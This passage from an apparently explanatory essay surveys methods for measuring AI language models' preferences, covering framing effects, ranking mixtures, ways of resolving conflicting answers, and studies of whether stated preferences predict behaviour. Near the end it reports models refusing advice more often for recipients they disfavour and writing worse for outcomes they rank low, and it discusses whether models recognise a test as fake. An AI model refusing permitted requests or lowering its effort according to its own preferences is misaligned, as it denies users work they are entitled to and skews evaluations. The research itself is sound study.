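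The exchange rates were less stable than the rankings. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest ratio of utilities across the five conditions was 2.47 times the lowest. Part of this variation comes from dividing by small numbers. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of no change to zero, so if the utility of an outcome barely better than no change moves from 0.1 to 0.2, every ratio with that utility in the denominator halves. But when they compared human lives with $1 million or $100 million, the ratio still varied by a factor of about 1.9.

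These may not be contradictions. A model writing a video script may pick whatever would suit the video, and would then be answering a different question. Trhlik and colleagues don't try to determine whether the model's preferences change or only its guess about what the user expects. The task is part of the background, like the quarrel between the cinema-goer's friends, so the researcher should likewise state it, vary it, and record separate weights if the answers differ. Leaving out the task doesn't produce a neutral answer. With no task, all five models ranked richer Western countries higher than they did on average across the conditions, and with the video script they ranked them lower.

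Irrelevant text seems to affect a model's answers much less than a task does. The software logs that Mazeika and colleagues put before their questions had little effect, perhaps because logs contain no clues about who will read the answer.

Some preferences also persist when the task changes. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) had six models plan a story by picking 20 requirements from a list of 200, with 50 each about style, events, characters and setting. The models picked style requirements 78% more often than event requirements. When the instructions emphasised creativity, the models picked 19% fewer requirements about events, 29% fewer about characters and 36% more about setting, but their preference for style didn't change significantly. A single figure for a model's sensitivity to instructions would hide this difference, so each preference needs its own standard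 deviation.

### Changing one feature of the outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closer to single-change comparisons. They took 100 of the outcomes from the 2025 study and had a language model write seven versions of each, from worst to best, by varying one property. When models compared two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average, and even the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, did so 91% of the time. These were easy comparisons, because the researchers had kept only outcomes where another model, GPT-5.5, agreed with the intended order.

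Ajayi and colleagues then compared each version with 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers the fourth version to some statement should also prefer the fifth, which is better. So as the versions improve, the model should never choose them less often over the same statement. This held for only 59.5% of the combinations of outcome and statement. They conclude that earlier research overstated how coherent models' preferences are.

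The figure can make models look less consistent than they are, because a combination fails if the share falls at any of six steps. If each step is independently in the right order 92% of the time, all six will be in order only about 60% of the time. Each version is also a new sentence, so some of the falls may come from its wording rather than the property that was supposed to change. The measure can also be too lenient, because a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes, since the share stays at zero. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, at 80%, but its choices showed a significant upward trend in only 58% of cases, compared with an average of 77%.

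Reasoning before answering helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4.

| Model | Never falls, without reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

The medium-sized model did best in both columns, which doesn't fit the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that coherence increases with size. Reasoning doesn't reliably help, since it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 80% to 71%.

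Blumer and colleagues also tested pairs that differed, as far as possible, in only one feature, sometimes with very different results from ordinary pairs. In ordinary pairs, multiples of ten won between 37% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, so the models seemed to avoid them or have no preference. In the single-change pairs, being a multiple of ten raised the win rate by 31% to 35% from a baseline of one half. Multiples of ten have other features that may lower their win rate in ordinary pairs, such as being even. But a researcher can't change whether a number is divisible by 10 without also changing whether it is divisible by 2 or 5, so some of the effect may come from those features.

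### One ranking or several

The results so far are consistent with each model having a single ranking that its answers vary around. Chawla and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with seven open-weight models and four tasks, each with 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in four wordings and in both orders, with the options labelled by random letters. Two of the wordings gave the model a role, such as professional comedian.

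The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks x over y 80% of the time, and y over z 70% of the time, it should pick x over z at least 80% of the time, because x is further ahead of z than of y. If it does so only 65% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. Chawla and colleagues averaged the shortfalls over all sets of three items. They did the same for simulated choices that depended only on how far apart two items were in a single ranking. In nearly all cases, the real models had larger shortfalls than the simulation.

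Mixing different wordings could have caused this, so they repeated the test separately for each combination of wording and order. The excess shortfall remained every time. Its typical size was between 2.6 and 9.2 percentage points for the moral dilemmas, depending on the model, and between 0.02 and 6.3 points for the cities. The smallest of these, 0.02 points, is statistically detectable but has no practical importance.

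Models with random utilities, including Thurstone's, satisfy the condition only if every outcome has the same spread, though Chawla and colleagues state that all of them satisfy it. Suppose wine has a mean utility of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 3, while tea and coffee have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5. Thurstone's formula predicts that the agent will pick wine over tea 57% of the time, tea over coffee 92% of the time, and wine over coffee 69% of the time. The last figure is 23 points below the 92% that the condition requires, even though the means give a single ranking. Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own spread, so the test doesn't refute their model.

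Preference loops are stronger evidence, because Thurstone's model with independent utilities can produce them only by chance. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

To explain such cases, Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and uses one of them for each answer. Consider three agents who rank desserts as follows:

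- maple pie, cherry pie, mousse
- cherry pie, mousse, maple pie
- mousse, maple pie, cherry pie.

None of the agents has a loop in its preferences, but their combined answers form one if a randomly chosen agent answers each question. Cherry pie then beats mousse, maple pie beats cherry pie, and mousse beats maple pie, each two-thirds of the time.

They fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model's choices and calculated an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if only one ranking is used and 2 if two are used equally.

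| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |

(* The fitting procedure did not settle properly.)

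Adding rankings always improves the fit to existing data, so a mixture of rankings should be judged by how well it predicts choices between pairs left out of the fit. In most cases, the mixture predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities.

The mixture can't explain all the excess shortfalls, though, because Gemma 4 31B had them on the moral dilemmas, the cities and the half-lives, where it needed only one ranking. Unequal spreads might explain those. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't separate several rankings from noise that affects related items together, as with the two red buses that a passenger likes or dislikes on the same days.

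The results for factual questions make it harder to interpret the mixture as a set of values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States by population. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it 41st in its main ranking and 3rd in two others, which together accounted for 41% of its answers. The model presumably doesn't have competing values about a city's population. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, but they think the rankings for moral dilemmas do reflect different values.

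The statistics alone can't support that distinction, because both cases produce the same pattern. It also requires evidence that the separate rankings make sense as moral views. There is some evidence of this for people, whose answers to the same dilemmas split into a main ranking that protects children and pregnant women (59% weight) and another that protects doctors and executives (26%). Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the main human one (correlation 0.68). But Gemma 3 12B's two main rankings resemble neither human ranking, and one of them spares a pregnant woman while sacrificing a child in a pushchair. These rankings look more like the confusion about Denver than a different moral view.

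Suppose a model ranks a child above an executive by 2 in 60% of its answers, and the executive above the child by 3 in the rest. The mean weight is 0 and the standard deviation is about 2.4, although no single answer expressed indifference. This split could come from a conflict of values or from a general sensitivity to wording, and factual questions could serve as a control. If the model's answers about city populations vary just as widely under the same changes in wording, the researcher has little reason to read the split over the child and the executive as a conflict of values.

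## What to do when answers disagree

Before fitting a utility function, a researcher has to decide how to handle conflicting answers, like those about the child and the executive. They can average the answers, give the preference less weight, split it into two preferences, ask the agent which answer to keep, or leave the outcomes unranked. The right choice depends mostly on why the answers differ.

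| Why the answers differ | What to do |
|---|---|
| The differences have no pattern, or push equally in both directions | Average the answers |
| One preference varies much more than others about the same outcomes | Give it less influence |
| The answers depend on a fact about the outcome | Split the preference |
| The agent thinks one of its answers was a mistake | Keep the other answer |
| The wording reverses the answer, and no wording is clearly better | Leave the outcomes unranked |

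### When averaging works

In one of Armstrong's examples, someone bids for chocolate at an auction. They value their favourite kind, milk or dark, at €40 and the other at €30. Before the bidding, the auctioneer mentions either 60 or 0. Hearing 60 adds €10 to the bid, and hearing 0 subtracts €10. A person who prefers milk chocolate bids €50 or €30 for it, and €40 or €20 for dark. Averaging the two bids for each kind gives €40 and €30, the correct values.

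Suppose the auctioneer always calls the milk chocolate "sweet" and the dark "sour", and that for some people "sweet" adds €10 to a bid and "sour" subtracts €10. Someone influenced this way who prefers dark chocolate will make the same bids as the first person, so averaging over the announcements gives the wrong favourite. Averaging removes an influence only if the researcher varies it and it shifts answers equally in both directions.

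Averaging choices can also pull the result towards 50%. Goldin and Reck (2018) point out in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* that this happens in a referendum if the wording sways some voters and half the voters get each of two wordings. Suppose 70% of voters ignore the wording, and 70% of those support the proposal. The other 30% follow whatever the wording suggests. Total support is then 49% + 15% = 64%, so a proposal that needs two-thirds will fail, although 70% of the voters who ignore the wording support it.

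The same thing can happen with a single agent. Suppose a language model responds to the content of the question in half of all askings, and in those it picks x over y 90% of the time. In the other half, it picks whichever option comes first. Averaged over both orders, it picks x 45% + 25% = 70% of the time, and the estimated Thurstone gap falls from 1.28 to 0.52. The estimate still ranks x above y, but it makes the preference look less than half as strong as it is.

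### Subtracting the standard deviation

Armstrong's sorting robot might want its less certain preferences to count for less. *Full toy model for preference learning* proposes reducing each weight by its standard deviation before combining the weights. The table applies this rule to the robot's weights after the two earlier meta-preferences.

| | Standard deviation | Rubes, before | Rubes, after | Bleggs, before | Bleggs, after |
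|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 1 | 19 | 18 | 18 | 17 |
| Right bin over floor | 2 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 2 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Utility in the right bin | | 9.84 | 9.00 | 9.22 | 8.40 |

The standard deviations here are inferred from Armstrong's final utilities, 9 for rubes and 8.40 for bleggs. If they are whole numbers and the same for both objects, only 1, 2 and 2 produce both utilities. The earlier formula (a² + b²)/(2a + b), where a is the weight for right bin over wrong bin and b is each of the other two weights, then gives 405/45 = 9.00 for rubes and 353/42 = 8.40 for bleggs.

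If the default procedure has three times the weight of this meta-preference, mixing the new utilities with the old ones makes a rube in the right bin worth 9.63.

The rule hardly affects what this robot would do, because both utilities fall by about 9% and their relative sizes barely change. The rule matters more when some preferences are much less consistent than others. The tenant who wanted a blue front door had a weight of 0.1 for it, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a weight of 10 for a garden, with a standard deviation of 10. After the subtraction, the door has a weight of 0.08 and the garden has a weight of 0, so the resulting utility function still depends on the colour of the door but no longer on the garden.

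This happens because the rule treats variation in the answers as evidence that the preference is weak. Asking the tenant more questions wouldn't help. Subtracting the standard error, which shrinks as the researcher adds phrasings, would be more reasonable. With 25 independent phrasings, the standard error for the garden is 2, which leaves a weight of 8.

A penalty makes sense when it is worse to act on a preference the person may not really have than to ignore one they do have. Someone might want an AI to sell their house only if they would favour selling it in almost any mood. But that justifies caution about selling houses, while building the penalty into the utility function applies the same caution to every decision, including minor ones the person could easily reverse.

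### Inverse-variance weighting

Statisticians usually deal with unreliable measurements by leaving the values alone and giving them less influence. Each squared error is divided by the variance of the answer, so the robot's utilities minimise

(x + y − a)²/s₁² + (x − b)²/s₂² + (y − b)²/s₂²,

where x and y are again the steps from the floor to the right bin and from the wrong bin to the floor, s₁ is the standard deviation for the direct comparison of the bins, and s₂ is the one for each comparison with the floor. With s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 2, the minimum is at

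x = y = (4a + b)/9,

which is 9.67 for rubes and 9.11 for bleggs.

For rubes, the gap between the two bins is then 19.33. This is close to the robot's direct answer of 19, which has four times the weight of either comparison with the floor because its standard deviation is half as large. The two comparisons with the floor imply a gap of 22. Inverse-variance weighting always gives a value between the direct and implied gaps, whereas Armstrong's subtraction gives 18, which is below both.

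Unlike energy minimisation, it also separates the size of a gap from its importance, so a firm "I don't mind" can affect the result. If the robot consistently gives 0 for right bin over wrong bin, with a standard deviation of 1, and gives 12 for each comparison with the floor, the fitted gap between the bins is 2.67. Under Armstrong's original rule, the gap is 24.

The tenant's garden keeps its full weight of 10 under this method because no other answer conflicts with it. That is the best estimate of the preference, but someone who sees only the utility function won't know how much her answers varied, so the researcher should publish the standard deviations too.

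A more serious weakness of inverse-variance weighting is that consistent answers aren't always accurate. Among the fifty wordings about numbers, it would give the most weight to the one that asked language models which number they would "put first", although that is a question about sorting. An answer that never varies would get infinite weight, so the researcher has to set a minimum standard deviation.

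Standard deviations are also hard to estimate from a few phrasings. A preference's influence depends on the square of its standard deviation, so the wide confidence interval in the earlier four-phrasing example leaves the proper influence uncertain by a factor of about 40. Unless there are many phrasings, it is safer to estimate one standard deviation for a group of similar preferences than a separate one for each.

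### Splitting the preference

Sometimes the answers disagree because the researcher has recorded two preferences as one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data. They prove that standard methods of learning from human feedback implicitly combine hidden contexts by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot.

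Suppose a researcher asks someone which drink they would like now, but doesn't record the time. In the morning, when 60% of the questions are asked, the person ranks coffee first, then tea, then wine. In the evening they rank tea first, then wine, then coffee. Coffee beats tea in 60% of their direct comparisons. But tea wins 70% of its comparisons overall, and coffee only 60%, so the Borda count puts tea first. If the researcher had never mentioned wine, coffee would have come first. Recording the time removes the problem, because the person wants coffee in the morning and tea in the evening.

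However, splitting a preference by everything that affects the answers would be a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, note that if every feature of a decision counted as part of the options, each option would be available in only one decision, and no choice would tell us anything about another. To decide which features count, they suggest imagining that someone else chooses on the person's behalf. A red car is still red when somebody else picks it, so its colour is part of the option. A number that the chooser has just heard affects only the act of choosing, so economists would call it a frame.

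By this test, when the person answers is a frame, unlike when they drink, which is part of the outcome. Sam will be at the cinema whoever buys the tickets, so the researcher should split the preference about Tom according to whether Sam is there. Whether the question mentions that a violin is handmade is a frame, even though being handmade is a fact about the violin.

Bernheim and Rangel accept that people may draw the line in different places. Even a clear line may not determine which answer to use. Suppose someone decides at breakfast to skip dessert that evening, but then orders it. One could trust the morning decision because temptation didn't affect it, or the evening one because the person only fully appreciated the dessert then, and the choices alone don't determine which to trust.

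### Asking the agent which answer to keep

The researcher could show the person both answers, explain the contradiction in a one-step hypothetical, and ask which answer they stand by. Armstrong proposed this to give rationality an explicit role in resolving conflicts. Because the verdict may depend on how the researcher explains the contradiction, Armstrong would look at the whole distribution of verdicts. If the person usually favours the same side after hearing most of the relevant arguments, that side can reasonably be considered their rational view. If the verdict changes with the order of the evidence or the time they have to think, the preference seems much weaker.

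He expects people like himself to agree on whether the expected number of lives saved should outweigh most other considerations in medicine, but to have very different views on population ethics.

The researcher can also ask whether a particular consideration should matter. Someone may notice that an applicant's accent affects how they rate job interviews, and say that it shouldn't. Armstrong thinks it is better to ask whether accent should be relevant than to ask whether only experience and qualifications should be, because people consider very few possibilities at once.

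Armstrong lets the verdict override other preferences only if the person cares a lot about being rational. People don't always abandon a belief when they can't find the flaw in an argument against it, and he wouldn't want them to, especially if they aren't very good at reasoning. In a population ethics example from *Synthesising divergent preferences*, an AI predicts how someone would respond to an argument for the repugnant conclusion, which is that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. The person would accept the logic but find the conclusion emotionally unacceptable. Further argument makes this person's conflict clearer without resolving it.

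Another difficulty is that the verdict is also an answer to a question, so the question's wording may matter too. Bernheim and Rangel call a choice between choices a meta-choice, and they see no reason to give it more authority than the choices it is about. Justifying that authority would take a further choice, and so on, with "no logical stopping point". Each level could also contradict the one below it. The philosophers' answers about general moral principles sometimes depended on the cases they had just read, which suggests that this is a real problem.

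*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes Armstrong's agenda as sorting preferences by level and combining them from the top down. The number of levels is limited because people soon run out of preferences about their preferences. But they have probably thought least about the questions at the top, so those answers may be the most sensitive to wording.

A practical solution is to ask about the conflict at one level only and require a clear result. With a language model, the researcher could explain the contradiction in ten different wordings and accept a verdict only if at least nine answers agree. A model that chose at random each time would pass about 2% of the time. If the model fails, asking about its verdicts is unlikely to help, so the researcher should leave the outcomes unranked. The researcher can't repeat the question this way with a person, so they should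 treat the person's verdict as one more piece of evidence.

### Ranking only what no framing reverses

Bernheim and Rangel designed their method for deciding what is good for a person whose own choices conflict. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, however the choice is framed. Any other pair remains unranked.

Suppose a student would pay up to $16 for a cordless keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one. These were the average prices in the lowest and highest groups in the experiment with social security numbers. The keyboard then ranks above $10 and below $60, but is unranked against $30. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012), in *Behavioral Fair Social Choice*, use such upper and lower bounds to measure how well off people are. If someone took the keyboard away, more than $56 would certainly compensate the student and less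 than $16 certainly wouldn't.

The method can also handle loops if the researcher knows what the person would choose from every set of options, not just from every pair. In the dessert example, the person picks cherry pie over mousse, maple pie over cherry pie, and mousse over maple pie. Suppose they pick maple pie when offered all three. They never pick cherry pie when maple pie is available, or mousse when cherry pie is available, so maple pie ranks above cherry pie and cherry pie above mousse. Maple pie and mousse are unranked because the person picked each of them at least once when the other was available.

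This procedure leaves no loops, because the person must choose something from the set of all the options in a loop, and whatever they choose can't rank below anything else in that set.

The drawback is that each new framing can remove rankings but never add any. Suppose an agent prefers x to y, and each framing has only a 2% chance of reversing its answer. The chance that x still ranks above y is 90% after five framings, 36% after 50 and 2% after 200, so a researcher who tests many framings would end up with almost nothing ranked.

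If the agent makes random mistakes, the researcher should ask each wording several times, take the most common answer, and perhaps tolerate a few reversals between wordings. Ranking x above y when the agent prefers x in at least 95% of wordings would be a reasonable compromise. This only slightly weakens the guarantee against loops. If the answers to each wording are free of loops, any loop in the combined ranking must contain at least 20 outcomes.

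Bernheim and Rangel would also exclude choices that people make when they misunderstand their options. American visitors to Britain are sometimes hit by cars because they look only to the left before crossing, and we don't conclude that they wanted to be hit. For a language model, answers to the question about which number to "put first" are good candidates for exclusion. Other cases are less clear, and Fleurbaey and Schokkaert note that deciding which choices are suspect is partly subjective. Bernheim and Rangel suggest labelling doubtful cases as provisionally suspect, so that anyone who disagrees can check how much difference excluding them makes.

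Fleurbaey and Schokkaert argue that even if people have complete preferences, a better method would not fully reveal them. Researchers can learn about preferences only through questions and choices that influence the answers, so any cautious estimate will have gaps. They also doubt that people can rank every possible life. For example, someone who has been ill for many years may have no idea what trade-offs they would make in near-perfect health.

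### People whose choices do not shift

To use Bernheim and Rangel's method, a researcher has to know how the same person would choose under each framing. Goldin and Reck developed a method for groups in which each person chooses only once. In their example, 40% of an internet company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. The method makes four assumptions:

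- The framing doesn't change what people actually prefer.
- Which framing a person sees is unrelated to their preferences or to how easily a framing sways them.
- People who would choose the same option under both framings really do prefer it.
- The framing pulls everyone it affects in the same direction.

Under these assumptions, anyone who chooses against the default would make the same choice under the other policy. The 40% who opt in would therefore also share their data under the opt-out policy, and the 35% who opt out would also refuse under the opt-in policy. So 75% of customers are consistent, and 40/75, or 53%, of those prefer to share their data. In general, if a share p₀ picks an option when the framing discourages it and p₁ when the framing encourages it, the share of consistent people who prefer it is

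p₀ / (p₀ + 1 − p₁).

We can apply this to the philosophers who read about the deadly disease, of whom 32% gambled with one wording and 79% with the other. If the wording about deaths never made anyone more cautious, 32% would have gambled with either wording and 21% with neither. Then 53% of the philosophers were consistent, and 60% of those preferred the gamble. Averaging the two results gives 55.5%, which is closer to one half, as in the referendum. If the wording about deaths did make some philosophers more cautious, at least 60% of the consistent ones preferred the gamble.

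These figures leave out the people whose choices shift. If those people have no real preference, as some argue, there is nothing more to find out. Otherwise the researcher has to estimate what they prefer. Goldin and Reck did this for employees at a large American company that changed its pension scheme from opt-in to opt-out. The share who joined was 49% before the change and 86% afterwards, so 63% of employees were consistent, and 78% of those preferred to join. The share of all employees who preferred to join could be between 49% and 86%.

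The 78% is probably too high for all employees, because groups with a larger share of consistent employees also had a larger share who preferred to join. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 75% of all employees preferred to join. They estimated 69% using a model in which people keep the default when the choice matters little to them.

A similar approach for a single agent would keep only the comparisons that come out the same under every wording. But those would mostly be the comparisons with large gaps, so they are a poor guide to the others. Many single-change comparisons involve small gaps, so discarding the inconsistent ones could remove much of what the researcher wanted to measure.

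The third assumption can also fail without making someone's choices inconsistent. Someone might refuse to join a pension scheme under either policy because they are too impatient to save, and regret it later. The bids of the person who always heard dark chocolate described as "sour" were consistent in the same way.

### Choosing and reporting the phrasings

All these methods depend on which phrasings the researcher uses. Suppose a researcher asks a robot how much better the right bin is than the wrong one. Five plain wordings give preference strengths of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22. Two wordings that mention an inspector is coming give 28 and 30, and two that mention someone will empty the bins soon give 10 and 12.

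| Phrasings included | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Weight after subtracting the standard deviation | Influence under inverse-variance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five plain ones | 20.0 | 1.6 | 18.4 | 1 |
| Plain ones and inspector | 22.6 | 4.6 | 18.0 | 0.12 |
| All nine | 20.0 | 6.5 | 13.5 | 0.06 |

The first and last rows have the same mean, but the four extra phrasings lower the penalised weight by more than a quarter and the preference's influence by 94%. Someone who wanted the robot to neglect sorting could add unusual wordings in pairs whose effects on the mean cancel out. In the second row, adding two wordings that produced unusually strong answers raises the mean but slightly lowers the penalised weight.

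Neither five nor nine is automatically the right number, because the mean and standard deviation describe the answers to some population of questions, and the researcher has to say which. The inspector and the emptying of the bins are facts about the situation, so a researcher who thinks they matter to the robot should ask about them separately. If the question is meant to cover sorting in all ordinary conditions, the researcher should include inspections and bin-emptying about as often as they occur.

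Defining the question and checking the wordings in advance, as Kishore recommends, makes it harder for researchers to pick wordings because of the results they give. It also helps if several people write the candidate wordings, including people who hope for different results. If there are more acceptable wordings than the researchers can use, they should draw some at random from each type, such as questions, commands, and wordings framed as gains or losses. Otherwise, if a language model writes forty similar questions and two commands, the commands will have almost no effect on the result.

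The best sample also depends on how the researcher will use it. A random sample is suitable for estimating a mean, but it may miss a rare wording that reverses the answer. Such a wording would matter for Bernheim and Rangel's rule, so a researcher applying that rule should search for one. The researcher should exclude any wordings found this way from the mean and the standard deviation, because the search targets unusual answers.

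The researcher should publish the full list of phrasings, the average answer to each, the number of times each was asked, and any phrasings they excluded. A reader who thinks the inspector belongs in a separate question can then remove those two answers and recalculate the weight. It also helps to show how much the mean changes when each phrasing is left out in turn. In the example with all nine phrasings, leaving one out gives a mean between 18.75 and 21.25. If two groups of question writers get clearly different means, the researcher should report both, since the difference may come from how each group understood the question.

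## Whether stated preferences predict behaviour

A researcher can average, weight and split conflicting answers to get a stable estimate of a preference, but the estimate may still be wrong. Psychologists distinguish reliability, which means getting the same answer each time, from validity, which means that the answer reflects what the researcher wants to measure. Suppose a woman tells ten surveys, each worded differently, that she would pay £20 a year towards her local park, but gives nothing when the council asks for donations. An eleventh wording wouldn't have helped, because something, perhaps a wish to seem public-spirited, inflates her answer every time.

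Low reliability limits how well stated preferences can predict behaviour. If two measurements contain independent random errors, the correlation between them can't be higher than √(r₁ × r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their reliabilities. When people rated the same moral dilemmas a week apart, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. The correlation between such ratings and behaviour could therefore be at most √0.66, or 0.81, even if both depended on exactly the same values and researchers could measure the behaviour without error. If the measure of behaviour had a reliability of 0.5, the limit would be 0.57. Even perfectly consistent answers can have no correlation with behaviour.

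*The Personality Illusion* studied how language models describe their own personalities. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant made these descriptions more stable, and made the traits correlate with each other much as they do in people. But the traits the models reported didn't reliably predict what they did.

Broad traits are weak predictors of specific actions in people too, so their weak predictions in models may be due more to the questions than to the models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* compared personality questions with questions about whether a model intended to do a specific thing, using 11 models and four tasks. When the question and the task were in the same conversation, intentions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, but personality traits didn't. This favours narrow questions like Armstrong's. However, a model that has just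 stated an intention has that statement in its context, and may only be staying consistent with its own text.

### Imaginary and real payments

People tend to name a higher price when they don't have to pay it, which economists call hypothetical bias. The usual explanation, which *Alignment Revisited* (2025) summarises, is that people's statements tend to reflect their ideals, their intentions and what is socially desirable, while their actions also reflect constraints and trade-offs.

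If everyone overstated everything by the same factor, Armstrong's method would be unaffected, because only the ratios between weights matter. Suppose someone says they would pay £30 for a concert and give £40 to a flood appeal, but would really pay £15 and give £20. Both answers are double the real amounts, so their ratio is correct. But if the real amounts are £25 and £10, the answers put the two in the wrong order, and no single correction factor can fix that. The bias is presumably larger for things people feel they ought to value, so it would probably distort moral preferences more than tastes.

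Real stakes don't remove every problem, since preference reversals persisted when students played their bets for money. But past choices can be a good guide to later ones. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), AI agents predicted people's choices from either those people's earlier choices or their stated preferences. The agents that used earlier choices did better on average, and two well-selected choices were enough to predict as well as the statements did. Part of this advantage may come from the earlier choices having the same format as the ones being predicted. In the gambling experiments, too, choices agreed much better with other choices than with prices.

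### Offering models the outcomes they prefer

Language models have no money to spend, but a researcher can make an outcome depend on how well the model works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) did this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* to test whether models try harder for outcomes they prefer.

Zhou and Ackerman first measured the preferences of seven models in four areas. Three areas concerned saving lives, and the fourth concerned political policies. The outcomes in the first three varied in how many lives were saved and in the religion, country or animal species of those saved. For each of the 28 combinations of model and area, they fitted a Thurstone model, as Mazeika and colleagues had, and used it to predict choices they had held back.

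| Model | Average accuracy over four areas | Lowest accuracy in any area |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.3% | 92.8% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.3% | 91.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 93.8% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 93.6% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93.4% | 88.9% |

All 28 passed the 85% threshold that Zhou and Ackerman had set. When two outcomes differed only in how many lives were saved, the one that saved more almost always had the higher utility. Both results indicate that the measurements are reliable.

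The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt said that if the model's entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund some outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. Each model wrote two versions of each piece, from prompts that differed only in the promised outcome. One outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. A panel of three other language models then picked the better version without being shown the promised outcomes. There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and area, or 8,400 in total.

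Zhou and Ackerman also ran three comparisons to check that writing quality could change and that the judges would notice. The table shows how often the first version in each comparison won, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
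| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes made no significant difference for any of the seven models on any of the four tasks. Asking for more effort significantly improved performance in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and calling the model world-class did so in 10. The harmful outcomes, such as funding for research into ethnically targeted bioweapons, made the writing worse.

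Zero successes out of 28 is weaker evidence than it seems, because more than half of the pairs ended in ties, leaving an average of 138 decided pairs for each combination. After correcting for 28 tests, a combination would have counted as a success only if the preferred outcome won about 64% of those pairs, so the tests could easily have missed a modest effect. The overall figure is more informative because its 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 48.7% to 53.6%. Even at the top of that range, the preferred outcome would win only about 7 more of every 100 decided pairs than it lost.

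### Why the promises had no effect

The models weren't writing their best, even for outcomes they preferred. Zhou and Ackerman compared entries written for preferred outcomes with entries written for a standard prompt, which promised treatment at a children's hospital. The entries for preferred outcomes won 48.6% of the time, although entries written after a plea for effort easily beat those for the same standard prompt. An agent that wanted the outcome and could write better would presumably have done so. This counts against one possible explanation for the similar quality of the essays, that a model has no reason to save effort. Such a model would write its best essay to save one cockroach as readily as to save 60 people, even if it cared a great deal about the difference.

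A larger difference in utility didn't reliably make the preferred version more likely to win, which is some evidence against another possible explanation, that the stakes were too small. The preferred version won 57.3% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the largest differences. But according to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, this result came entirely from the political policies, and the models seemed to be writing worse for policies they ranked low rather than better for those they ranked high. Letting the models reason before writing essays also made no difference.

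A reader of the post suggested that the models could probably recognise that the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes in the same competition did change the models' writing, and that their written reasoning rarely mentioned that it might be fake. The change in writing isn't decisive, because a model that has learned to avoid helping with bioweapons may react the same way when the bioweapon is fictional. The written reasoning is better evidence, though it depends on models writing down their suspicions.

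Zhou and Ackerman conclude that choices between pairs reveal a ranking of outcomes but not desires that motivate work. They add that preferences that look dangerous are therefore not necessarily a safety concern, and the post goes further, calling them "likely not a safety concern". But their experiment covers only one way a preference could affect behaviour. Earlier attempts with standard tests of science, mathematics and programming had failed because even the strongest plea for effort didn't raise the scores. The seven models tested also didn't include the most capable ones available, which were too expensive.

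### Preferences that do affect what models do

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that whether a model's stated preferences predict its behaviour depends on the behaviour being tested. They had five models rank 72 possible donation recipients, then tested each model in separate conversations.

| Behaviour | Relationship with the model's stated preferences |
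|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to give to | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 between 36 recipients | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give advice | More refusals for less preferred recipients in all five models |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slightly better for preferred recipients in two models, the reverse in one, no clear effect in two |
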